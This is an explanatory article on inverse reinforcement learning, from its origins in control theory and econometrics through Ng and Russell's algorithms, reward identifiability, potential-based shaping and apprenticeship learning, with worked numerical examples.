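# Inverse Reinforcement Learning and How Its Aims Differ from Value Alignment

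## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning pose, and where did it come from?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, and the name also covers the methods that try to solve it. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer writes down a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem to machine-learning researchers in 1998, although control engineers had posed a version of it in the 1960s and economists in the 1980s. The field began with other purposes, but some researchers later proposed IRL as a route to value alignment, meaning AI systems that act in accordance with human values.

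### From reward to behaviour

IRL models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a driver commuting to work, the states are the situations the driver can be in: at the junction near home, on a clear ring road, in a jam on the ring road, on the side streets, or at work. The actions are the roads the driver can take from each state. The dynamics are the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For example, turning on to the ring road might lead to clear traffic with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, here minus the number of minutes the next stretch takes. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1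 reduces the weight of later rewards, multiplying a reward one step ahead by $\gamma$, a reward two steps ahead by $\gamma^2$, and so on.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take the ring road, and leave at the next exit if it jams" is a policy. Its value from a given state is the discounted reward it accumulates on average:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

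Write $V(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can reach from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

An action's value, $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that this equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1, and that the best policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

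Some numbers make this concrete. The ring road is 5 minutes from home, and a clear run from there takes another 10. Going by the side streets takes 10 minutes and then 12. A driver caught in a jam can sit it out for 30 minutes or leave at the next exit and arrive in 20, so the value of being in the jam is −20. With a discount factor of 0.9, which is steep for a commute but keeps the sums visible:

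- ring road: −5 + 0.9 × (0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × −20) = −15.8
- side streets: −10 + 0.9 × −12 = −20.8

The driver should take the ring road. This is the forward problem: reward and dynamics go in, behaviour comes out.

### From behaviour to reward

Now suppose an observer who knows the roads and the odds of a jam sees the driver take the side streets every morning. If only minutes count, the driver is making a mistake. But perhaps the driver dislikes jams beyond the time they take, so that each one lowers the value of a trip by a further $w$. The value of the ring road then falls to −15.8 − 0.18$w$, and the side streets become the better choice once $w$ exceeds about 27.8. The observer can conclude that this driver would accept at least roughly 28 extra minutes to avoid a jam.

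This example is a small IRL problem. The observer starts with the states, the actions, the dynamics and the discount factor, plus either the demonstrator's whole policy or a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. In the example, every $w$ above 27.8 makes sense of the behaviour, which suggests that behaviour alone rarely determines a single reward.

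The inference also assumes that the driver chooses well and has correct beliefs about the roads. A driver with no special dislike of jams would also take the side streets if they wrongly believed that the ring road jams on more than about three mornings in four. Economists deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual odds. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption and point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make it implicitly.

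### Copying a driver and understanding one

If the goal is only to make a machine drive like the demonstrator, a reward may be unnecessary. Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, using recorded states as inputs and actions as labels. It doesn't require knowing the dynamics or assuming that the demonstrator chose well. However, its mistakes compound. One wrong turn puts the model on a street where the demonstrator never drove, and without examples from there, it is more likely to make another mistake. The course notes *Inverse RL* explain that supervised learning assumes the states met in use resemble those met in training, but the model's own errors change which states it meets.

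A second weakness is that a cloned policy doesn't adapt when the world changes. Suppose the city widens the ring road and the chance of a jam drops from 20% to 5%. The cloned policy still takes the side streets, because the record contains nothing else. An agent that had inferred a jam cost of 40 would recalculate, value the ring road at −16.25 and the side streets at −20.8, and switch. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) argues for learning rewards on these grounds. Even a small change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies and at most needs extending to new states. The argument holds only if the inferred reward is close to the real one. A jam cost of 200 fits the old mornings exactly as well as 40 does, but an agent that inferred 200 would stay on the side streets after the widening.

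Apprenticeship learning falls between copying a demonstrator's behaviour and inferring their reward. It aims for a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, and any reward it infers is only a means to that policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example of a task for which it is hard to specify how to trade off the various aims. Their algorithm assumes that the demonstrator maximises some weighted combination of known features, and uses IRL to look for the weights. They acknowledge that it may never find the demonstrator's true reward, but they prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, as measured by that unknown reward. This is enough for an engineer who wants a car that drives well, but a transport planner who wants to know what people would pay to avoid a jam needs the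 reward itself.

Researchers use the term "apprenticeship learning" inconsistently. Rawat and Rust list it and behavioural cloning as other names for imitation learning, but they also call IRL an effective form of imitation learning. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, treat apprenticeship learning and IRL as similar but distinct. The important distinction is whether the researcher wants the reward for its own sake.

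### Control engineers and a bus garage

Control theorists studied the inverse problem before machine learning researchers did. Engineers use optimal control theory to derive a controller, such as an autopilot, from a loss function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In 1963 Kalaba and Bellman published *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) stated the problem in the form that later work took up: find every loss function for which a given controller is optimal.

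Kalman solved it for a narrow class of systems. The machine under control and the controller are both linear and do not change over time, the engineer can measure the full state, there is a single control variable, and the loss is quadratic. His answer uses the return difference from classical feedback engineering. Roughly, one cuts the feedback loop at a point, sends in a signal of a given frequency, and compares it with the signal that comes back. A stable controller is optimal for some loss of this kind if and only if the magnitude of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. This means that the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the components. Engineers had long valued feedback for reducing the effect of such variations, and Kalman's theorem connected that older practice with the new theory of optimality. Some stable controllers fail the test, so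 the theorem also showed that a controller may not be optimal for any such loss.

The economist John Rust asked about a person what Kalman had asked about machines. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. Operations researchers had written extensively about such decisions, but they assumed an objective and derived the best replacement rule from it. Rust described his paper as solving the "inverse" problem, inferring the objective from the recorded decisions.

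The problem fits an MDP well. The state is a bus's mileage since its last engine replacement, and the action each month is to keep the engine or replace it. Keeping it incurs running costs, which rise with mileage and include Zurcher's own sense of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it cost 8,062 dollars on average for the buses Rust modelled. No ledger recorded the goodwill cost, so Rust had to infer it from Zurcher's decisions. Zurcher supplied maintenance records on 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and Rust estimated the model on 104 of them.

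Rust could draw one such inference from the raw figures alone. A new engine for the more recent buses cost about 25% more than one for the 1975 models, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles and 14.6 months earlier on average. Rust reasoned that the newer buses' running costs must climb faster with mileage, since the earlier replacements would otherwise make no sense. His full estimate inferred costs systematically, using two nested loops. The outer loop chose cost parameters, the inner loop solved the Bellman equation for them, and the outer loop then adjusted them until the predicted replacements fitted the record as well as possible. Rawat and Rust find the same two-level search in both the economics and the machine-learning literature, with the outer loop searching for a reward and the inner loop computing the optimal policy for it.

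Two of Rust's decisions stand out against later IRL work. First, he assumed that Zurcher saw things about each bus that the records left out. Zurcher replaced some engines before 90,000 miles while others lasted beyond 380,000, which no strict rule based on mileage alone could produce. Second, Rust treated the optimality of Zurcher's decisions as a hypothesis to test. He therefore chose a professional with over 20 years in bus maintenance, who had had plenty of time to learn and good reason to decide well. IRL papers have more often assumed that the demonstrator is competent.

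Rust's paper became a key reference for dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that estimates preferences from sequences of choices. Economists estimate these preferences to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust compare the choice economists face, whether to summarise behaviour or estimate the preferences behind it, with the choice machine-learning researchers face between imitation learning and IRL.

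### Russell's question and the first algorithms

Russell (1998) brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. According to Arora and Doshi's survey, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. His references are consistent with this, and include studies of foraging bees, of how birds learn to sing, and of the speed at which a horse breaks from a trot into a gallop. The horse illustrates the problem, because it may change gait to save energy or to spare its legs, and an observer who sees only the change has to work out which.

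Rawat and Rust describe econometrics and IRL as having independent origins. That seems right for the methods but less so for the question, because Russell's references also include a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people follow Bellman's principle and a 1978 study of labour demand by the economist Thomas Sargent.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) developed algorithms for this question in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like Kalman, they began by characterising all the objectives under which the given behaviour is optimal, but they worked with reward functions in MDPs. They then gave procedures for choosing one of these reward functions, both when the observer knows the entire policy and in the more realistic case where the observer has only a limited number of trajectories. They defined the problem as extracting the reward from optimal behaviour, and so assumed the optimality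 that Rust had tested.

They had two motivations, which Rawat and Rust quote. The first is scientific. If reinforcement learning is a plausible model of how animals and people learn, a researcher who wants to use the model needs to investigate what reward the learner is pursuing. The second is practical, to build an agent "that can behave successfully in a particular domain". Chess has an obvious reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but scrambling an egg and driving have no such ready-made reward. When a person can do a task well but cannot write down what makes it well done, a demonstration may be the easiest way to convey the reward.

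The two motivations set different standards for the inferred reward. A biologist who concludes that a horse changes gait to save energy, when it actually does so to spare its legs, is wrong even if the model predicts every recorded change of gait. An engineer can accept the wrong reward as long as the agent trained on it performs well.

Ng and Russell still had to explain why an engineer should learn a reward when it is possible to learn the policy directly. They answered that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". For example, in a town with 1,000 junctions and three ways out of each, the driver's full policy takes 2,000 numbers, two free probabilities per junction. If the driver cares about time, jams and tolls, the reward takes three weights.

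A reward function is not always shorter than the policy it explains, however. One that assigns a separate number to every state and action is longer, so the saving comes from someone having already picked out the few features that matter. Turning three weights into a route also takes a model of the roads or a great deal of trial and error. The claim is best read as an assumption that what people want from a task is usually simpler than what they do to get it. That seems reasonable for driving. Whether it holds for everything a person values is a much larger question, which Ng and Russell's argument did not need to settle.

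The abstract of *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. It doesn't mention safety or human values.

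## Why can many different rewards explain the same behaviour?

In the commuting example, penalties of 40 and 200 for a jam fit the driver's record equally well, and recording more mornings would not help an observer choose between them. Ng and Russell characterised which rewards fit a given policy and showed that this kind of ambiguity is normal in IRL.

### The test a reward has to pass

The algebra is easier to follow with two states than with a road network. In state A, an agent can press button 1 to move to state B or button 2 to stay in A. State B is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there whichever button it presses. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees that the agent always presses button 1 in A and wants to know which rewards would make that the best choice.

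Ng and Russell assumed a finite number of states, a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state, and an observer who knows the whole policy. Let $a_1$ be the action that the policy picks, with the actions relabelled so that it has the same name in every state. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

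The value of the policy is the reward in the present state plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$. This is a set of linear equations, and it has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1:

$$V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action does better in any state. The agent collects $R(s)$ whichever action it takes, so the reward drops out of the comparison and only the value of the next state matters. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes this as $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ for every other action $a$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

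$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

The inequality has to hold in every row, which means in every state.

In the two-button world, the value of B is $R(B)$ collected forever, or $10R(B)$, and the value of A is $R(A)+9R(B)$. Pressing button 1 in A is optimal when the value of B is at least the value of A, which simplifies to $R(B)\ge R(A)$. In state B the buttons do the same thing, so the agent's choice there reveals nothing. The observer therefore learns only that B's reward is at least as high as A's. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe the same ambiguity in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

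The reward $R = 0$ satisfies the condition in any environment and for any policy, because it makes the left-hand side of the inequality zero. Every outcome is then equally good for the agent, so everything it does counts as optimal. Any constant reward has the same effect. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) adds another degenerate solution for rewards that may depend on the action, which gives a positive reward for whatever the demonstrator did and zero for anything else. A reward built this way can explain any policy, including one full of mistakes.

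The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Since Ng and Russell's condition is linear in $R$ with zero on the right, multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward. The set is therefore unbounded. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define the feasible set for three models of how a demonstrator acts, one strictly optimal and two that allow some randomness, and it is unbounded in all three.

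Researchers differ on which states the definition of the feasible set should cover. Earlier work required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state. According to *Offline Inverse RL*, that target is unrealistic for an observer with a fixed set of recordings, unless the recordings cover every state. Lazzati and Metelli require optimality only in states that the demonstrator's policy can reach. This is easier to check, but it enlarges the feasible set because the demonstrator's choices in unvisited states no longer constrain the reward.

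### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

The zero reward is easy to rule out by hand. A more troublesome family of alternatives comes from work on speeding up reinforcement learning. Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end, so engineers often add extra rewards along the way, for example for getting closer to a goal. These additions sometimes teach the agent something the engineer did not want. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which additions are safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

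Their answer is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential as it moves:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $E$ takes the average over where action $a$ might lead. To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra payments along a trajectory. The agent receives $\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)$ on the first step, then $\gamma^2 h(s_2) - \gamma h(s_1)$ on the second after discounting, and so on. Each term cancels with one in the next payment, and in the long run only $-h(s_0)$ remains. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

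Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to keep the best policy optimal. In a single, fixed world, other changes can also preserve the best policy. If the agent already prefers button 1, for example, an extra penalty on button 2 doesn't affect which policy is best, although the penalty isn't a shaping term.

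Engineers can use this freedom to greatly shorten training by choosing the right potential, but it is a problem for an observer trying to infer a reward, because $h$ can be any function of the state.

### When the buttons swap

Suppose that the true reward in the two-button world is 1 for each step in B and 0 in A. Then $V(B) = 10$, and $V(A) = 0 + 0.9\times 10 = 9$. Now shape this reward using the value function itself as the potential, so that $h(A)=9$ and $h(B)=10$:

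| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Button 1 in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Button 2 in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| Either button in B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Both rewards make button 1 the best choice in A, but they describe different preferences. The true reward favours being in B, whereas the shaped reward only penalises pressing button 2 in A.

Suppose the wiring is swapped, so that button 2 leads to B and button 1 stays in A. An agent with the true reward presses button 2, reaches B and collects a total value of 9. An agent with the shaped reward would get −0.9 for pressing button 2 and nothing afterwards, or 0 for pressing button 1 forever. It therefore keeps pressing button 1, never reaches B and earns 0 under the true reward.

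The failure comes from averaging over the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell attached the shaping term to the transition, so the agent loses 0.9 for *staying in A*, whichever button caused it. With that reward, an agent would correctly press button 2 after the swap. The table instead attaches the penalty to *pressing button 2*, which makes the reward depend on the old wiring. An observer who has only seen the old world cannot know which form is right, because in that world pressing button 2 and staying in A always happened together.

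Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which holds that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy. A new government policy changes the dynamics, and Rawat and Rust warn that rewards no observer could tell apart under the old dynamics can then imply different behaviour.

### How much a softmax demonstrator gives away

A demonstrator that always takes the best action reveals only which action is best. A less consistent one reveals more. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

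$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how random the choices are. In Cao and colleagues' version, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the values $Q$ include that bonus. With $\lambda = 1$ and the true reward, an agent in the two-button world presses button 1 in A about 79% of the time. How often it presses the worse button shows how much worse that button is.

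Even so, this does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that the rewards consistent with a softmax policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward, and $v$ is then the demonstrator's value function under that reward. The last two terms are a shaping term with potential $-v$. So for a softmax demonstrator in a known world, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity.

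Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The two-button world has four rewards, one for each button in each state. The policy gives two independent probabilities, one per state, which leaves two unknowns, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$. With $n$ states, $n$ unknowns always remain, however many actions there are.

Setting $v = 0$ gives the simplest feasible reward, $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly. In the two-button world, its values in A are −0.24 for button 1 and −1.55 for button 2. The formula doesn't include the dynamics, so an agent with this reward would copy the demonstrated behaviour in any world, as in behavioural cloning. After the swap, it would still press button 1 with probability 0.79, while the real demonstrator would switch to pressing button 2 with that probability.

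### An anchor in every state

The observer is one number short in each state, so one way to identify the reward is to assume a value for one. Economists call this a normalisation. In every state they pick an "anchor" action and treat its reward as known. Rawat and Rust trace results on this kind of identification to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The method also assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, the dynamics and the form of the randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

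The ratio of two actions' choice probabilities gives the difference between the actions' values, but not the values themselves. The anchor action's known reward and the choice probabilities determine that action's value. The ratios then give the values of all the other actions, and the Bellman equation converts the values into rewards.

The inferred rewards are reliable only if the anchors are right. For the demonstrator who presses button 1 in A 79% of the time, suppose the observer correctly assumes that button 2 in A has a reward of 0 and button 1 in B has a reward of 1. The calculation then gives button 1 in A its true reward of 0. If the observer instead assumes that button 1 in B has a reward of 0, the calculation gives button 1 in A a reward of 9. This model fits the recorded choices just as well, but it attributes the value of being in B to pressing the button that leads there. After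 the swap, it would predict that the demonstrator almost never presses button 2.

Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. It is most convincing when one of the available actions really does have a known payoff. They cite research by Lee and colleagues on people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. A reader can always stop, and it is reasonable to assume that someone who has stopped pays nothing and gets nothing from the story. A driver on a motorway has no such option, because even stopping has a negative reward that the observer would have to know.

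Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not on which button the agent presses. In the two-button world, this is enough to infer from the 79% that B's reward is exactly 1 higher than A's, whereas a strictly optimal demonstrator showed only that B's reward is no lower. Adversarial IRL uses a version of this assumption to try to remove shaping. But the assumption can't always be made. Cao and colleagues note that for some observed policies it's unclear whether any reward that ignores actions would fit, and Rawat and Rust consider the assumption unrealistic for most economic choices, where actions have costs of their own.

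### Watching the demonstrator in a second world

An observer who would rather not assume part of the reward can collect different data. The swap that showed the shaped reward was wrong could also have been used as an experiment to rule it out. If the agent changes to button 2 after the swap, its reward comes from being in B. If it keeps pressing button 1, its reward depends on which button it presses.

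Cao and colleagues proved this formally. Suppose an observer sees two softmax demonstrators, or one demonstrator in two settings, with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward fits both sets of choices, up to an added constant. Observing choices cannot determine that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour.

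In the theorem, "enough" means that only constant differences between rewards count as shaping in both worlds. A false reward can fit both observations only if its difference from the true reward counts as shaping in both worlds, so it can differ only by a constant. The two wirings of the buttons meet this requirement. Two agents with the original wiring and different discount factors would also meet it, because an agent that cares less about the future is less drawn to B, while a dislike of button 2 itself would count the same for both.

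The conclusion is weaker for a strictly optimal demonstrator. Cao and colleagues contrast their theorem with results by Amin and Singh, who showed that observing such a demonstrator in several well-chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. The scale cannot be determined because an optimal agent makes the same choices whether the reward for B is 1 or 1,000, while a softmax agent makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger.

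Some applications may not need the true reward, as long as the inferred one works in new environments. Rawat and Rust credit Rolland and colleagues (2022) with showing that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, a reward that fits all of those environments transfers to new ones, even when the data do not fully identify the reward.

In practice, most observers cannot change the demonstrator's environment, and Rawat and Rust describe experiments that do so as a luxury. A transport planner may get a natural experiment when a city closes a road, but someone studying past bus maintenance has only the existing records. Even when a second environment is available, the theorem requires the demonstrator's reward to be the same in both, and people who move to a new city may change what they want as well as how they travel.

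### What a deadline reveals

A single world can be enough if the task ends at a known time. Suppose that the softmax agent in the two-button world has exactly two presses, starting in A, and that nothing counts afterwards. On the last press, its choice depends only on its preference between the buttons themselves. Under the true reward it has no such preference, so it presses each button half the time. On the first press, the next state matters too, and the agent presses button 1 about 71% of the time. From the difference between 50% and 71%, the observer can work out how much more reward B gives than A.

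Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed this situation for softmax demonstrators in deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result. Cao and colleagues explain that the argument needs a finite horizon and a reward that stays the same over time. The demonstrator must also be able to reach every state, and to reach all of them in the same number of steps.

Ordinary routines can violate that last requirement. For example, someone might be at home every night and at the office every day, whichever route they take between the two. If the reward for being at home rises by 9 and the reward for being at the office falls by 10, the two changes cancel over each day at a discount factor of 0.9, and no choice of route can affect them. An observer can therefore watch this person for years without learning how much they like being at home or at the office. If the person can sometimes spend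 an extra day at home, the cycle breaks and the ambiguity can disappear. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments where actions have random outcomes, in which the demonstrator needs a sufficiently varied set of actions in each state.

If the reward itself can change from one step to the next, the deadline no longer helps, because a shift in behaviour might reflect a change in the reward. For this case, Shehab and colleagues choose the feasible reward that changes least often and give an efficient algorithm for finding it. This rule is sensible if the demonstrator's aims are mostly stable, but the behaviour alone cannot confirm that assumption.

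### Passing the test on paper

These theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. Under that assumption, a set of linear equations determines whether two environments differ "enough", and almost any small difference will do. When the observer has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of recordings, the size of the difference matters a great deal.

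Suppose the second world differs from the first only in that each button has the other's effect 1% of the time. The pair satisfies the condition, so exact data would determine the reward up to a constant. But the chance that the demonstrator presses button 2 in A differs by only about a third of a percentage point between the two worlds. If the observer's estimate of that chance in the second world is off by one percentage point, the inferred gap in value between A and B is off by nearly 5, when the real gap is about 1.5. If the buttons always swapped effects in the second world, the same error would shift the inferred gap by only about 0.05.

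Cao and colleagues explain that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they magnify errors in their inputs. They call good conditioning "often a key requirement in practice". A researcher who plans to observe people in two environments should therefore ask how strongly their behaviour will differ between the two, because showing that the environments differ is not enough.

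All of these results also assume that the demonstrator has rational expectations and that the observer knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. If either assumption is in doubt, the reward becomes ambiguous again. When the reward is known, however, an observer can instead use choices to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research by Anderson and colleagues on where professional tennis players choose to serve. The server almost certainly wants to win the game, so the researchers could use these choices to infer what the players believed about their chances.

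### Whether the ambiguity matters

An observer rarely needs to remove every ambiguity about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) propose judging the ambiguity of a data source by how the reward will be used. They catalogue the changes to the reward that would leave each kind of data the same, and the changes that would leave the result of each use the same. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every change that preserves the data also preserves the result of that use.

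In the two-button world, whether the shaped reward is good enough depends on its use. It is as good as the true reward for training an agent to act in the original world, but useless for training one to act after the swap, and wrong for a scientist who wants to know what the demonstrator likes. The same comparison helps with choosing data, and Skalse and colleagues use it to explain why combining data from several tasks, or from different kinds of source, can remove ambiguity that each leaves on its own.

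Rawat and Rust report similar findings in economics, where Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and later van der Laan and colleagues, showed that data can answer some counterfactual questions without identifying the reward. For example, suppose someone in the two-button world offers the agent 1 for every press of button 2 in A and leaves the wiring alone. Under the true reward, staying in A is now worth 10 and going to B is worth 9, so the agent should switch to button 2. The shaped reward gives the same prediction, because both rewards rise by the same amount and the dynamics have not changed. By this reasoning, an analyst can often predict the response to a new tax or subsidy from a reward that would mispredict the response to a new road, which changes the dynamics.

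When the ambiguity does matter and no further data are available, the observer has to choose how to handle it. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is right. Others look for the policy that does least badly under the worst feasible reward, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. The third group averages over the feasible rewards, which requires a weight for each one.

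Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward favours some behaviours before anyone has observed the agent. In the two-button world, if the four rewards are drawn at random between −1 and 1, button 1 is the better choice in A for 65% of the draws. This is because B has two buttons the agent could keep pressing forever, and so two chances of a good one, while A has only one such button. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose setting the weights so that every policy is equally likely at the start, then planning with the average of the rewards that fit.

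## How did the first algorithms choose one reward?

Infinitely many rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, so an algorithm that returns only one needs a rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the demonstrator's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most algorithms of the next eight years also used some kind of margin, but their designers cared more about the resulting behaviour than about whether the reward was the demonstrator's own.

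### The widest gap

In each state, take the value of the action the demonstrator picks and subtract the value of the next best action. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that maximises the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\Big[Q(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big]-c\sum_s|R(s)|$$

The reward must also satisfy their optimality condition, and no $R(s)$ may exceed a fixed limit in either direction. Without the limit, no reward would be best, because doubling a reward doubles every gap. The gaps rule out the zero reward if the penalty is small enough. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty, called an L1 penalty, favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and that the coefficient $c$ sets how strongly. The whole problem can be written as linear inequalities, so a standard linear-programming solver can solve it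 efficiently.

The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls these preferences "natural heuristics", and the commuting example shows why they are only heuristics. Any jam penalty above about 27.8 minutes explains why the driver avoids the ring road. If the penalty for a minute of travel is fixed, each extra minute of jam penalty widens the gap between the two routes by 0.18. The program would therefore never choose 40, even if that were the true jam penalty. It chooses the largest jam penalty the limit allows when $c$ is below 0.18, and when $c$ is above 0.18 it chooses 27.8, at which the driver barely prefers the side streets.

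An algorithm cannot find a separate reward for every state when the state is continuous, such as a position and a speed. For these problems, Ng and Russell assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. This requires two other changes, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). The algorithm checks the optimality condition at a sample of states, since it cannot check all of them. It also penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, because there may be no weights that make the demonstrator's policy optimal.

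Their third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the demonstrator's by averaging over trajectories. A linear program then finds the weights that make the demonstrator look best compared with the policies found so far. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats the process.

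Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. In an example where only one state had a reward, raising the penalty coefficient made the estimated reward simpler. The trajectory algorithm's loop became the basis of the best-known early method, though the Brown slides describe the algorithm itself as an important first step that was not very practical or efficient.

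### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng kept the weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ lists $k$ features of a state, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane, and $w$ lists their weights. The value of a policy is then

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\right]$$

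The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. A policy affects its value only through these $k$ numbers. An observer can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging over recorded trajectories, without knowing $w$.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
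2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is no more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose there are two features and the demonstrator's totals are (6, 4). The first policy has totals of (2, 1), so it falls short by 4 on the first feature and 3 on the second. The weights that best separate the two are (0.8, 0.6), with a margin of 5. Suppose the best policy for those weights has totals of (5, 6). This policy has too little of the first feature and too much of the second, and the next weights are about (0.86, −0.51), with a margin of 1.9.

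The second weight is now negative, although the demonstrator may well value that feature. Each round's weights push the learner towards the demonstrator's totals, and they need not resemble what the demonstrator wants.

When the loop stops, an engineer can inspect the policies it found and choose one, or mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The mixture may match the demonstrator only on average. If a demonstrator spends half of every journey in each of two lanes, mixing a policy that stays left with one that stays right gives similar average totals, but no single journey looks like the demonstrator's.

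### Why the weights can be wrong

If the learner ends with totals of (5.9, 4.1) and the demonstrator's true weights are (0.7, 0.3), the demonstrator's value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 and the learner's is 0.7 × 5.9 + 0.3 × 4.1 = 5.36, a gap of 0.04.

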